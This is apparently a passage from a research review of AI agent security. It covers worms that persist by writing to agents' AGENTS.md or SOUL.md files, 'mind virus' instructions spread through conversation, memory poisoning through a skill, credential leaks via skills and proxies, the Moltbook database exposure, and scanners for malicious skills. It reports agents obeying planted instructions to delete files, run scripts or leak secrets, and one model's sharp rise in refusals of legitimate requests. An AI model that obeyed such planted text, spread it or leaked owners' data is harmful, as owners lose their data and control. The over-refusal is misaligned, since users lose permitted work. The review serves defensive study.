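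*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested a worm on unmodified OpenClaw agents in an isolated network. In conversation, an infected agent tried to get a clean one to add start-up steps to AGENTS.md, a file that OpenClaw loads at the beginning of every session. One step carried out the attacker's task, and another told the agent to pass the instructions on whenever it was active in a shared channel. A trial counted as a success only if the clean agent saved the instructions, carried out the task after a restart and then passed the instructions on in response to an ordinary message.

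The worm succeeded in 63% of 2,250 trials. The rate ranged from 40% for agents running on Kimi-K2.5 to 84% on MiniMax-M2.5, and it also varied by route. In a separate experiment, apparently on MiniMax-M2.5, the researchers let the worm spread through up to five hops from one agent to the next.

| How the carrier passed on the worm | Success, all five models | Average length of chain (at most 5) |
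|---|---|---|
| By recommending a malicious skill | 82% | 4.8 hops |
| By sharing a link to the attacker's web page | 51% | 4.1 hops |
| By writing the instructions into the chat | 55% | 3.0 hops |

The chains were shortest when each agent had to write out the instructions itself. The wording changed as agents passed the instructions on, and an order from a coordinator turned into a suggestion from a colleague. But a skill or a web page stays the same however many agents recommend it. Attackers can therefore use a skill registry to spread a worm as well as to steal, since the agents only need to pass on a recommendation.

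For some models, more agents passed on the worm than carried out its task. With Kimi-K2.5, 48% of agents carried out the task and 55% passed on the instructions. An agent that refuses the harmful task can still infect others, so the formula for R should use the chance that an agent obeys the order to copy the text, not the chance that it carries out the task.

Zhang, Wei and colleagues multiply their success rates by an assumed five contacts per cycle. They don't need the third factor because their success rates already include passing the worm on. The result is 5 × 0.84 = 4.2 new infections per infected agent per cycle for MiniMax-M2.5 and 5 × 0.40 = 2.0 for Kimi-K2.5. They then project the spread through 40,000 OpenClaw agents, assuming that owners clean up 5% of the infected agents each cycle. Even with Kimi-K2.5, about 95% of the agents would end up infected.

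This projection depends on contacts that were unusually favourable to the attacker. The carrier had up to eight turns of conversation and up to three attempts to persuade its target. The first attempt succeeded only 46% of the time on average across the five models. Moltbook offers few chances for this sort of persuasion. Zhang, Mei and colleagues found that 88.8% of its comments replied directly to a post and that no thread went deeper than four levels.

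A much lower success rate could still be enough for the worm to spread if agents stay infected for a long time. If 5% of infected agents are cleaned up in each cycle, an agent carries the worm for 20 cycles on average. With five new contacts per cycle and a success rate of 1%, it would infect 5 × 0.01 × 20 = 1 other agent, which is the threshold for sustained spread. Nobody knows the real success rate on an open site, and we would learn more about the danger by measuring it than from this projection.

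### Persuasion without an exploit

Papadopoulos and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic, asked whether ideas and goals can spread between agents through conversation alone. They call ideas that spread this way "mind viruses". To find effective ones, they had a language model write candidate texts, tested how well each spread, and had the model revise the best over several generations.

The first experiment used a team of six agents on a coding project. One agent started with the idea and could only send messages to the others. An agent counted as infected if it clearly argued for the idea in the notes it left in its memory file at the end. A call for AI systems to dominate humans spread in teams running on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, but not in those running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Concern for the welfare of AI systems spread on every model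 except DeepSeek V3.2, whose agents didn't write it into memory.

Some teams dropped their work altogether. One group of Haiku agents that had picked up an enthusiasm for whales stopped building its software and began planning a system to translate whale calls. But when the first agent with such an idea could reach only one other agent, the idea usually spread no further than that second agent.

The second experiment tested longer chains. A carrier met a clean agent, and each had ten turns to send messages and edit its own files. Both then lost their conversation history, and any newly infected agents went on to meet other clean ones. The researchers developed four instructions for this setting: to advertise a cryptocurrency, to tamper with a programmer's files, to delete a user's files, and to download and run an unknown script. All four spread at fairly steady rates on Haiku 4.5 and Gemini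 3 Flash. An instruction to send out secrets had some success on Gemini 3 Flash but failed completely on Haiku 4.5.

Ideas that didn't call for a specific action often changed as they spread. A claim that agents owed their existence to American technology turned into a claim about the type of computer they ran on. The number of infected agents stayed about the same, but their claim was no longer the first agent's. Instructions to copy the text word for word prevented most of these changes.

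Resistance varied between models, and more capable models were not always more resistant. GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible to the four instructions as the smaller Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 4.6 refused even when the researchers had put the instruction in its own configuration file. It deleted the text and warned the agent it was talking to. The models date from the first half of 2026 or earlier. The researchers had tuned the instructions on only two of them, so the measured susceptibility of the others may be too low.

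Agents with no task and no defined role were easier to infect. Agents with work to do often focused on it and did not pass the instruction on. A short warning in the configuration file told agents to refuse any request that they were also supposed to pass on to others, and this stopped the four instructions completely. More than 150 new texts were then developed over 15 generations to get past the warning, but none spread beyond the first agent. This test used only Haiku 4.5, and a text that hides its demand to be copied might spread further.

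### Why memory matters

About 88% of infected agents in these chains wrote the instruction into SOUL.md, the file that OpenClaw inserts into the system prompt at every start. The other 12% saved it only in another file, which the agent might not open later. The table shows the results when these agents met their next partner, averaged over the four instructions.

| Where the carrier had stored the instruction | Partner infected | Carrier failed to pass it on | Partner did not accept it |
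|---|---|---|---|
| SOUL.md | 55% | 23% | 22% |
| Another file | 17% | 68% | 14% |

The main difference is in the second column of figures. An agent with the instruction in an ordinary file usually didn't mention it to its partner. When it did, the partner accepted it in 17 of 31 cases (55%), compared with 71% when the agent had it in SOUL.md. Where the instruction is stored therefore mostly affects the last factor in the formula, the chance that an agent passes it on.

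Papadopoulos and colleagues express the threshold, the number of partners an infected agent must meet to keep the instruction spreading, as 1/p, where p is the chance of infecting one partner. An agent with the instruction in SOUL.md, the file that defines its role, needs to meet about two others (1/0.55 = 1.8), while an agent with it in another file needs to meet about six (1/0.17 = 5.9). An agent that can rewrite SOUL.md can therefore spread the instruction much more easily than one that can only take notes.

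A post can also affect an agent's memory even if it contains no instructions. In *MEMORY Wins All*, a paper for a May 2027 conference, Seo, Choi and colleagues (2027) combined ordinary-looking comments with a malicious skill. The comments expressed opinions, such as a preference for one brand. The skill summarised social media for the user, but it also recognised the attacker's comments by a statistical pattern in their wording and had the agent save them to memory, with a note on which future decisions they might inform. When the user later asked which brand to buy, the agent consulted that memory.

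The test of this attack used a local site modelled on Moltbook. With six smaller or cheaper models, 96% to 99% of the agent's answers favoured the attacker's side, compared with an average of 18% without the attack. With GPT-5.5, the share rose from 42% to 91%.

The attack depended almost entirely on the skill. In a test on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Seo and colleagues removed the skill's rules for selecting and recording the attacker's comments. The attacker's side then got between 3% and 22% of answers, depending on the subject. In three of the four subjects, this was lower than the share without any attack. The comments alone were lost among the others on the site, and an attacker who could only post would have gained almost nothing. The experiment covered only one victim's memory and did not test whether that agent would go on to influence others.

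### Has an instruction spread in the wild?

So far, sustained spread from agent to agent has been shown only in the laboratory. To test whether their self-spreading instructions, or "mind viruses", would work on a real site, Papadopoulos and colleagues built a local imitation of Moltbook where agents could pass them on only by publishing posts, not by direct message. The method that had produced nearly all their other mind viruses failed there. Agents trusted posts less than direct messages, and unrelated posts weakened the instruction's effect. Even when a post infected its first reader, that agent's own version of the instruction was too weak to infect any others.

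They achieved moderate spread only by adding ordinary malware. They changed the script that one instruction told agents to run, so that it replaced the agent's SOUL.md file with an infected one. Each agent that ran the script then carried the complete text without any model having to reproduce it. This worked on Gemini 3 Flash.

They also searched about 1.4 million posts from Moltbook itself, dated up to 18 March 2026. After removing a large spam campaign for a cryptocurrency token, they looked for phrases such as requests to repost, and used a model to judge the roughly 35,000 posts that matched. About 2,000 posts, by some 400 authors, looked like attempts to spread an instruction. They then looked for later posts that shared a link or phrase with one of these, or had similar text.

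Seven accounts that posted at the same regular intervals wrote most of the copies of the m/askmoltys invitation, the most prominent of several groups of posts that at first looked like epidemics. A few other agents followed the invitation, but they stopped soon after the seven accounts did. This suggests that they had been responding to those accounts and not to each other, so the invitation spread one hop at most.

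A mock religion called Crustafarianism came closest to an exception. It asked agents to recruit others and to run an installation command that rewrote their SOUL.md and memory files. One agent wrote most of the posts, but others kept posting for a short time after it slowed down. But fewer than ten posts by other agents contained the installation command. People had also heard of the religion through news and social media, so some may have told their agents to join.

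Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that probably no instruction had spread successfully on Moltbook, though they describe their search as light. It would have missed instructions that agents reworded heavily or passed on by email or private message, and it did not cover cases after 18 March. But it covered the place where spread should have been easiest to see, and it found attempts by many authors, so the lack of a clear success is meaningful evidence that R on Moltbook was below 1 for the instructions people had tried.

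## What data leaks, and by which routes?

A malicious instruction can make an agent leak its owner's password or client list even if the instruction never spreads to another agent. Data also leaks without one, for instance when a website's database is open to everyone or an agent mentions something its owner would have kept private.

### What there is to lose

| Data | Where an agent meets it | What an attacker can do next |
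|---|---|---|
| Passwords and access keys | Settings files, the output of commands, messages | Log in as the owner, run up bills, enter other machines, empty a cryptocurrency wallet |
| Files and source code | The folders it works in, email attachments, shared drives | Sell them, blackmail the owner, search them for more keys or for flaws in the software |
| Conversations and memory | Its context, saved chats, memory files, private messages from other agents | Learn the owner's plans, or write an injection that suits this particular agent |
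| The owner's personal details | Email, calendar, memory files, account profiles | Impersonate the owner, or send the owner convincing fraudulent messages |

Keys are usually the most urgent loss, because an attacker can use them at once. *MalTool* (2026), which classifies what malicious tools do, distinguishes stealing a key from abusing it, such as by making huge numbers of requests to a paid service at the owner's expense. Unlike a leaked medical history, though, a stolen key can be cancelled. The four kinds of data overlap, since source code and conversations often contain keys.

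### Scripts that send keys, and scripts that print them

The most direct route is a script that reads a file and sends it to the attacker. In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026), Chen, Zhang and colleagues looked for leaks of passwords and keys in 17,022 skills, a random tenth of those on skillsmp.com in February 2026. They searched for skills that showed signs of handling credentials, ran 3,156 candidates in Claude Code with fake keys, and reviewed the 1,427 that behaved suspiciously. They confirmed leaks in 520 skills (3.1% of the sample), of which 83 were malicious and 437 careless.

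Sixty-eight skills sent credentials to an address that an attacker controlled. One of the malicious skills was advertised as a tool for fetching weather forecasts, but its script also read the user's credential file and sent off the contents.

The skills that leaked data through carelessness mostly did so through their output. In 352 of them, a script printed sensitive values, often because the developer had forgotten to remove a debugging line. Such a line does little harm when the values appear only on the developer's own screen, but in an agent they end up in the context, where a later injection can instruct the agent to reveal them.

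Of the 520 skills, 89.6% exposed a credential through at least one channel while running. Chen and colleagues call these skills exploitable, which is too strong, because a key that has only entered the agent's context has not yet reached an attacker. The most common channel, found in 394 skills, was the script's output. Of the 437 careless skills, 200 leaked in at least two of three ordinary runs, with no attacker involved. The other 237 leaked in at most one, and leaked more readily only when an attacker planted an injection in material they read.

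The files of 107 skills, some of them also among the 352, contained a credential, which mainly endangers the developer who published it. Most of these developers removed the credentials after Chen and colleagues reported them, but copies remained in more than 50 forks, so the developer also has to cancel the exposed credential.

### Sending data through a permitted account

An attacker can steal data without a script if the agent can send email. For example, the backup step in Marta's invoice skill could have been an instruction to email the client folder from her account.

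Many companies use data-loss monitoring software, which checks outgoing messages and uploads for suspicious content, such as card numbers, and for unusual senders or destinations. An email from Marta's agent could pass all these checks. It comes from her account and her laptop, through the mail service she always uses, and her agent may send dozens of legitimate messages a day. The agent can also summarise a confidential contract in its own words, so the software has no fixed pattern to match. If the agent publishes the summary on a forum, the attacker can read it there without revealing an address.

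Monitoring only outgoing traffic would still catch some thefts, such as an unaltered key in the body of an email. But it can't determine whether Marta wanted the message sent, because that depends on what she asked for and what the agent read beforehand, and the monitoring software has access to neither.

In tests by Chen and colleagues, 1,099 skills consistently transmitted credentials in ordinary use and resisted injections. The monitoring could not distinguish a legitimate login from a theft, so reviewers compared each skill's behaviour with its documentation. They judged 907 of the skills harmless, 181 careless and 11 (1%) malicious. An alarm for every transmitted credential would therefore have been false for 83% of the skills.

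Agents also type credentials into the wrong place. *CredLeakBench* (2026) tests whether they hand over credentials in response to phishing, meaning messages that imitate a trusted sender. Every model leaked some. When the task explicitly told the agent to log in, leak rates ranged from 19.9% to 76.7%. Without that instruction, all the models leaked less but refused more legitimate requests. Claude Opus 4.8's leak rate fell from 31.2% to 1.8%, while its refusal rate for legitimate requests rose from 6.6% to 88.3%.

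### Proxies between the agent and the model

Many agents reach their model through a proxy, also called a router, which offers several companies' models through a single API key. People use proxies to save money, to switch between models, or to get access in places where the provider restricts it.

A proxy between an agent and its model's provider can read everything that passes through it, even when the connections are encrypted. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the agent's encrypted connection ends at the proxy, which opens a second one to the provider. The proxy therefore holds the user's prompts, the output of the agent's tools and the model's replies as plain text. If a script has printed a key into the context, the proxy receives that too, probably many times, because agent software commonly resends the whole context in every round.

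Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*, tested 28 paid proxies and 400 free ones by sending their own Amazon cloud keys through them and monitoring whether anyone used the keys. Someone later used the keys that had passed through 17 of the proxies. One proxy also emptied a cryptocurrency wallet that the researchers had set up as bait.

All 17 were free proxies, according to Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer*. This doesn't show that paying makes a proxy safer. If paid proxies misused keys as often as free ones (17 in 400, or 4.25%), the chance of finding no case among 28 would be

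(1 − 0.0425)²⁸ ≈ 30%

The count is also a minimum, because a proxy that copies a key without using it leaves no trace its customers could see. However, *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (Crosley, 2026) notes that most of the proxies came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, so the study offers little evidence about large commercial services.

Liu, Shou and colleagues set up several badly protected proxies as decoys to see what data would pass through them. Strangers found the decoys and built them into their own services. The decoys then received traffic from 440 Codex sessions, which contained 99 different credentials. The users in those sessions had probably never heard of the decoys, because a user chooses only the first proxy, which can pass requests to another.

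A proxy can also alter what it passes on. Nine of the 428 proxies, including a paid one, inserted malicious code into the model's tool calls. This gives an attacker control of the agent without prompt injection, because the agent software receives a command that the model never wrote. In 401 of the 440 Codex sessions, the user had switched off approval for commands, so an altered command would have run automatically.

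Providers could sign their replies so that the agent's software would detect any changes, but Crosley points out that signatures would not protect keys, which the proxy reads before the provider does. Xie and colleagues propose handling the plain text in a hardware enclave, a part of the processor that the proxy's operator can't read. Their prototype blocked all four kinds of attack they tried, as long as the user's software checked the enclave before sending anything.

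### The Moltbook database

A platform can leak the data agents give it, no matter how carefully owners configure their agents. Moltbook leaked data within days of its launch. It kept its accounts, posts and private messages in a database hosted by Supabase. *Hacking Moltbook*, a report by the cloud security company Wiz, describes how the company's researchers browsed the site like ordinary visitors and within minutes found a database key in the code that the site sends to every browser.

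A public key of this kind is normal for Supabase. It is harmless if the developer has switched on row-level security, which determines the records each visitor can read or change. Moltbook had not, so the key gave anyone full access to the database. Schlicht had said publicly that AI wrote all of the site's code.

Wiz counted about 4.75 million exposed records, including access tokens for 1.5 million agents, details of about 17,000 human owners, and 4,060 private conversations between agents. Some conversations contained OpenAI keys in plain text, which would have let a reader use another person's OpenAI account. Another list held the email addresses of 29,631 people who had signed up for a planned developer product. Wiz reports a total of 35,000 exposed email addresses, but the owners and sign-ups add up to about 47,000. Wiz doesn't explain the difference, though some people may have been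 on both lists and some owners may have had no address on file.

The 1.5 million tokens gave access only to Moltbook accounts. Anyone with a token could post and send messages as the agent it belonged to, but could not read files on the owner's computer. 404 Media's report that anyone could take control of the agents referred to control over what they posted.

The evidence for the flaw is unusually good. O'Reilly, who had earlier inflated the download count of his own skill on ClawHub, found it independently of Wiz. According to Tech Newsday's *Moltbook backend misconfiguration allowed takeover of AI agents* (2026), 404 Media checked the exposed database and, with O'Reilly's permission, changed his Moltbook account to demonstrate the problem. But the detailed counts come only from Wiz, and other coverage, such as Fortune's report (2026), repeats them.

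O'Reilly offered to help Schlicht with the repair, which he said would take two database commands, but heard nothing for a day. Wiz made contact on the evening of 31 January, and Moltbook closed the last gap a little over three hours later, after four rounds of fixes. Tech Newsday notes that nobody can know how many earlier posts came from outsiders using the flaw.

### How a leak can become an injection

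After Moltbook blocked outsiders from reading the most sensitive tables in its database, Wiz found that outsiders could still edit public posts. Wiz proved this by replacing the text of one post with a harmless test message.

An attacker could have used the same access to add an instruction to a popular post. On their next visit, agents would have read it under the original author's name, with the votes the original text had earned. Wiz did not test whether any agent would obey. It also does not report being able to change Moltbook's heartbeat file, which would have been worse because agents fetch that file to follow its instructions.

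An attacker who could only read the database could still have used a stolen token to continue a private conversation in the name of an agent that the recipient already knew. They could have read the earlier messages to learn what the two agents usually discussed. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that agents trust direct messages more than posts, so the recipient would have been more likely to follow an instruction sent this way than one posted on the public forum. If the recipient had then sent back its owner's keys, the attacker could have used them to break into another service and repeat the process there.

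Moltbook could have ended this risk by replacing all the tokens. Closing the database would not have stopped someone who had already copied them from using the copies.

### What agents disclose on their own

Agents may also give away their owners' secrets simply because other agents do. *Got a Secret?* (Priyanshu, Vijay and Pahwa, 2026) tested this on a simulated version of Moltbook, with 2,533 agents created from introductions that real Moltbook agents had posted. Each agent had an invented owner, described by about 97 details on subjects such as health, money, work and family. The agents ran on three versions of GPT-5 and spent 25 simulated days reading, posting and replying in 124 communities.

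The agents wrote 111,209 posts and replies, of which about 2,500 (2.2%) disclosed something private about their owners. Facts about the owner's identity were the most common, followed by work, schedules and mental health. The rate varied from under 2% in some technical communities to over 16% in the community for introductions.

A reply was much more likely to disclose something if the reply before it had done so: 12.8% of the time, compared with 1.6% after a harmless reply. Priyanshu and colleagues read this eightfold difference as social contagion. (Their introduction says 5.1 times, which doesn't match these rates.) But the subject of the conversation could produce much of the same pattern. Suppose that 5% of replies are in communities where 16% of replies disclose something, that the figure elsewhere is 1%, and that agents don't influence each other at all. The chance of a disclosure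 right after another one would then be

(0.05 × 0.16² + 0.95 × 0.01²) / (0.05 × 0.16 + 0.95 × 0.01) ≈ 7.9%

and after a harmless reply it would be 1.6%. Contagion may well exist, but to measure it one would have to compare replies within the same community, or better still, change the preceding reply and leave everything else the same.

Priyanshu and colleagues also ran a more controlled test. They placed one agent at a time in a frozen copy of the site, where nobody answered it. To most versions of the site they added popular posts in which invented agents chatted about their owners' private lives, with up to one such post in every community. They told half the agents not to reveal private information. The test used seven models and ten owner profiles, for a total of 7,000 runs of 10 to 50 tool calls each.

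OpenAI's models had a reported privacy violation rate of 45.3%, compared with 19.95% in an earlier benchmark that used single requests. The instruction helped some models far more than others.

| Model | Posts and replies with a disclosure, no instruction | With the instruction | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,296 | 482 | −79% |
| GPT-5-mini | 2,889 | 2,194 | −24% |
| GPT-4o | 2,624 | 2,102 | −20% |

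Priyanshu and colleagues state that disclosure stayed above 37.8% even when agents were told to keep private details out of their posts. This is presumably an average, because GPT-5 would otherwise have had to write far less than before. In the most extreme case they describe, an agent given this instruction disclosed private details in 27 of its 29 posts and replies. That run shows that the instruction can fail almost completely, but it is one example out of thousands.

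These rates are probably too high for real agents. A small model, GPT-5-nano, judged every post without seeing the conversation around it, and could count an owner's name or job as a violation even where sharing it was reasonable. Priyanshu and colleagues call their figures an upper bound. The agents also had the owner's whole profile in their system prompt, although they didn't need it. A real agent usually has to look this information up, unless its memory file has grown into a similar profile.

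### Searching real posts for keys

On the real Moltbook, agents seem to publish keys very rarely. In *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) searched 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from the site's first 40 days for text in the format of a key, password or card number. They then tried to check the matches, for instance by using a key with the service it appeared to belong to.

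| Type | Different matches | Confirmed as genuine |
|---|---|---|
| Keys for Amazon, Google, GitHub or Stripe | 12 | 0 |
| Private cryptographic keys | 2 | 0 |
| Credit card numbers | 159 | 0 |
| Login tokens (JWT) | 12 | Could not be determined |
| Other possible keys | 12 | Could not be determined |
| Possible passwords | 55 | Could not be determined |

The paper's summary mentions credential leaks, but the search did not confirm any working credentials. Excluding card numbers, it found 93 different matches in about 8 million posts and comments, or one in 86,000. Even if all 93 were genuine, the leak would be small compared with the 1.5 million tokens in the open database.

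Agents may have published working keys despite the zeros. Some of the keys were several days old when Zerhoudi and colleagues tried them, so their owners may have already cancelled them. A search by format also misses a key that an agent has split up or described in words. And the collection contains only public posts, while the OpenAI keys that Wiz saw were in private messages.

The zeros do not contradict *Got a Secret?* either, because it mostly measured a different kind of leak. A sentence about an owner's depression or working hours has no fixed format, so a search of this kind would miss it. Zerhoudi and colleagues did find 1,237 different email addresses, but could not establish whose they were. How often real agents reveal personal details about their owners is still unknown.

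## Can a registry keep malicious skills out?

If the registry had refused to list "invoice-formatter", neither Marta nor anyone else would have found it there. A registry can decide whether to list a skill by examining what it contains and does, or by checking where it came from and whether it has changed. ClawHub has examined skills' contents and behavior since February 2026, and several research groups have measured how well this can work. Checks on origin and changes are mostly still proposals.

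### What each kind of check can see

The simplest scanners use pattern rules, which search for text typical of attacks, as Liu and colleagues did in the first step of their count. A scan takes less than a second, but a rule can only find what somebody has already described. Marta's backup step is an ordinary sentence with a web address, and many harmless skills contain sentences like that.

A language model can read the same files and assess whether they make sense together. It might notice that formatting an invoice doesn't require the whole client folder. But it can mistake carelessness for malice. VirusTotal's *What 17,845 GitHub Repos Taught Us About Malicious MCP Servers* (June 2025) reported that a language model had flagged nearly 8% of the MCP servers on GitHub as potentially built for attacks, and warned that code can be dangerously bad without malicious intent.

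Detonation means running the skill with an agent on an isolated machine and watching what it does, as Guo and colleagues did to confirm their malicious skills. This can reveal an upload whether a sentence or a script caused it, as long as the upload happens during the test.

The three versions of Marta's theft show where each check would probably succeed.

| | Backup step in SKILL.md | Upload in a script | Instruction added later to a web page |
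|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern rules | Unlikely to notice | Notice it if the code matches a rule | Cannot see it |
| Language model | Notices it if the step seems out of place | Notices it if it reads and understands the script | Cannot see it |
| Detonation | Notices it if the test agent obeys | Notices it if the script uploads during the test | Notices it only if the page has already changed |

Attackers can also disguise a skill without changing what it does. *Cloak and Detonate* (2026) tested disguised malicious skills and found that they usually got past scanners that only read files.

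### ClawHub and VirusTotal

ClawHub checks new skills with a database of known malware and a language model. According to OpenClaw's announcement, ClawHub packs each new skill into a ZIP file, calculates the file's hash and looks it up at VirusTotal. If VirusTotal has no analysis for that hash, ClawHub uploads the whole skill. VirusTotal's Code Insight tool then reads SKILL.md, followed by any scripts and resources it refers to. When VirusTotal introduced this analysis of skills, it was using Google's Gemini 3 Flash as the model.

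ClawHub automatically approves a skill if the verdict is benign, keeps it available with a warning if the verdict is suspicious, and blocks the download if the verdict is malicious. It rescans every active skill daily.

ClawHub's daily scan might catch a skill whose files have changed, as the Paperclip clones' files did on skills.sh. It doesn't help with a skill like AIR's, where only the page behind a link changed. OpenClaw calls the analysis "behavioral", but the steps it lists don't include running the skill with an agent. The scan also runs separately from publication, and it's unclear from the announcement whether people can download a skill before the result arrives.

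OpenClaw told users in its announcement that a clean scan doesn't mean a skill is safe. The Decoder quotes Steinberger, "Security is defense in depth. This is one layer. More are coming." He signed the announcement with two others, including O'Reilly, who became OpenClaw's security adviser after pushing his own skill up ClawHub's download chart.

Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, looked at what still got through between February and May 2026. By then ClawHub also had a scanner of its own, ClawScan. Unit 42 found five malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked:

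- Two posed as assistants for a stock-charting site and used the same kind of false prerequisite as ClawHavoc to install a password stealer. One had passed ClawHub's audit, and the other had no verdict.
- One was a disguised skill that installed a password stealer. Another security company, JFrog, had described it publicly in March, but in mid-May it was still available, with a clean verdict from VirusTotal.
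- One compared financial products and always recommended them through links that earned its author a commission. The author could change the list of products at any time.
- One had agents pool cryptocurrency in its operator's wallet before the launch of a new token, which the operator could buy first at the lowest price.

OpenClaw deleted all five and banned the accounts after Unit 42 reported them. The failure to catch the first pair is the most worrying, since ClawHavoc had made that trick well known three months earlier. Missing the last two is easier to excuse. They contain no malware, and an honest comparison site may also earn commissions, so detecting them with a scanner would require assessing whether the arrangement was fair to the user.

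Readers can't calculate a miss rate from the five cases because Unit 42 doesn't say how many skills it examined. Unit 42 also sells products that compete with free scanning. ClawHub announced on 1 June that Nvidia would help screen skills.

### How well detectors work on real skills

In *SKILLLITE*, Ou, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested several scanners on the 157 malicious skills that Liu and colleagues had confirmed and on 299 harmless ones. These are some of the results.

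| Scanner | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged | Seconds per skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco, rules only | 7.2% | 4.4% | 0.1 |
| Cisco, with a language model | 81.5% | 26.4% | 20.1 |
| SkillSpector, rules only | 15.9% | 13.7% | 0.4 |
| SkillSpector, with a language model | 20.9% | 20.7% | 6.8 |
| Tencent AI-Infra-Guard | 87.3% | 16.7% | 94.2 |
| SkillLite | 73.7% | 4.8% | 19.4 |

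When run with a language model, SkillSpector flagged malicious and harmless skills at practically the same rate, so its warnings on this test didn't help tell them apart. This matters because ClawHub displays SkillSpector's findings. The comparison is somewhat unfair, though, because Ou and colleagues ran SkillSpector with GPT-4.1-nano, a small model from 2025. It couldn't reliably finish the test with the model that most of the other tools used.

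SkillLite, Ou and colleagues' own detector, uses a small language model that can run on a local machine, which suits a company that doesn't want to send its skills to an outside service. Fixed rules first list everything the skill does that could matter for security, such as reading password files or contacting a server. The model then reads SKILL.md and lists the skill's purpose and the abilities it should need. Finally, it compares the two lists and decides whether the unexpected items have an innocent explanation.

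SkillLite relies heavily on comparing a skill with its stated purpose. Without that comparison, it caught 29.2% of malicious skills on another test set, down from 96.1%. But the skill's author writes the purpose. If Marta's skill were called "invoice formatting and off-site backup", the upload would be on the list of expected abilities. Ou and colleagues report that in most of the attacks SkillLite missed, the suspicious behaviour fitted the declared function.

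The results also depend heavily on the test set. In the same study, the rules-only version of Cisco's scanner caught 71.3% of the malicious skills in one collection, 25.7% of those in a second and 7.2% of the 157. The next table gives the error rates of SkillLite and two other new detectors, along with the test that produced each figure.

| Detector | Test set | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged |
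|---|---|---|---|
| Attention-based | 21 skills with planted injections, 120 harmless | 52–57% | 0% |
| SkillLite | MalSkillBench: 3,944 malicious, 4,000 harmless | 86.9% | 5.1% |
| SkillLite | SkillTrustBench: 2,863 malicious, 1,643 harmless | 96.1% | 5.0% |
| SkillLite | 157 real malicious, 299 harmless | 73.7% | 4.8% |
| SkillDetonate | 450 synthetic malicious, 150 harmless | 96.7% | 2.0% |
| SkillDetonate | 622 real malicious | 87.3% | Not measured |

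#### Attention-based detection

Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé (2026), in *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention*, start from the idea that a model can only obey an instruction that it pays attention to. They cut a skill into pieces such as paragraphs, list items and blocks of code, and have a very small language model read all of it. Each piece then gets a score:

score = Σ (tokens in the piece) average attention that the token receives

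A larger model judges only the five highest-scoring pieces, which keeps the cost low. Scanning 134,934 skills from LobeHub, ClawHub and skills.sh cost an estimated $34.

In the laboratory test, the detector caught 11 of 21 malicious skills, or 12 when the larger model checked ten pieces from each skill. Those ten pieces included the harmful instruction for about 20 of the 21 skills. So in most of the failures, the larger model received the harmful instruction but classified it as harmless, which suggests that finding suspicious text is easier than determining its purpose.

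Two of the researchers reviewed 359 skills that had been flagged on the public sites. They agreed that 131 were malicious and 27 were false alarms. Another 80 were tools for attacking or testing computer systems, which weren't aimed at the person installing them. The reviewers couldn't agree on the remaining 121. Etteib and colleagues report that 83% of the alarms were correct (131 of 158), but this leaves out the attack tools and the disputed cases. The confirmed malicious skills make up 36% of all 359. Two people with training in the field couldn't agree on a third of the cases, which suggests that any detector's error rate depends partly on who labelled the test set.

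#### SkillDetonate

SkillDetonate, the detonation tool in *Cloak and Detonate*, runs a skill with an agent in a sandbox that contains no real secrets. When the skill or the agent opens a password file, the sandbox returns a unique marker in its place. If a program reads the marker and then writes a file, SkillDetonate treats that file as marked too, even if the program compressed or encrypted the contents. If the agent includes the marker in a message, the tool can trace it to the original file.

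SkillDetonate reports a skill if marked data goes to an address that isn't on an approved list, or if the skill writes outside its permitted folders or installs a program from an untrusted source. If the skill creates new instruction files during the run, SkillDetonate gives those to the agent as well.

Tracking the data mainly keeps honest authors' skills from being flagged as malicious. Without it, SkillDetonate still caught 95.8% of the synthetic attacks, but its false positive rate rose from 2% to 16%. Many useful skills read a password and contact a server, and without the marker the tool can't determine whether the password went to the wrong place.

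The detection rate on real malicious skills was 87.3%. Most misses occurred because the test agent read the harmful instruction but didn't carry it out. That is good behaviour in an agent, but it means the test can miss a skill that Marta's agent might carry out if it runs on a more obedient model. Other misses occurred because the attacker's server was no longer online or the run exceeded the 15-minute limit. Help Net Security points out that an attacker can also use prompt injection to steer the agent away from the harmful step during analysis.

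The true detection rate for real attacks could be lower. The test used 622 of the 703 real malicious skills that Guo and colleagues collected, most of them from two accounts. The researchers left out the other 81 because they couldn't reproduce the skills' harmful effects in a single Linux sandbox. Counting those 81 as misses would lower SkillDetonate's rate to about 77%.

Testing one skill takes about 153 seconds. At 500 new skills a day, ClawHub's pace in early February, one machine could test them all in about 21 hours. Etteib and colleagues found 30,228 skills on ClawHub, and retesting them all every day would take about 54 machines.

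### Most alarms would be false

As in Liu and colleagues' count, malicious skills are so rare that most alarms from a detector with an 87% detection rate and 2% false positives would be wrong. The table assumes a registry runs such a detector on 100,000 skills. It uses the lowest and highest shares of skills that reviewers confirmed as malicious in the large counts, 0.16% on two general registries and 1.9% on ClawHub.

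| | 0.16% malicious | 1.9% malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious skills | 160 | 1,900 |
| Caught (87%) | 139 | 1,653 |
| Missed | 21 | 247 |
| Harmless skills | 99,840 | 98,100 |
| False alarms (2%) | 1,997 | 1,962 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 139 / (139 + 1,997) = 6.5% | 1,653 / (1,653 + 1,962) = 46% |

The number of false alarms is nearly the same in both columns. The share of alarms that are correct is seven times higher in the second column only because there are more attacks to find.

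SkillDetonate's 87% detection rate was measured on real malicious skills, but its 2% false-positive rate was measured on harmless skills from a synthetic benchmark. Nobody has measured its false-positive rate on ordinary skills from a registry. The 2% also comes from just three false alarms in 150 runs, apparently on 50 skills in three versions each. Even if the runs were independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4% to 5.7%. If 0.16% of skills are malicious, 26% of alarms would be correct at the low end of that range and 2.4% at the high end.

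A registry that blocked every flagged skill would stop 139 attacks and turn away about 2,000 honest authors. If it only added a warning to each flagged skill, users would learn that the warnings are usually wrong.

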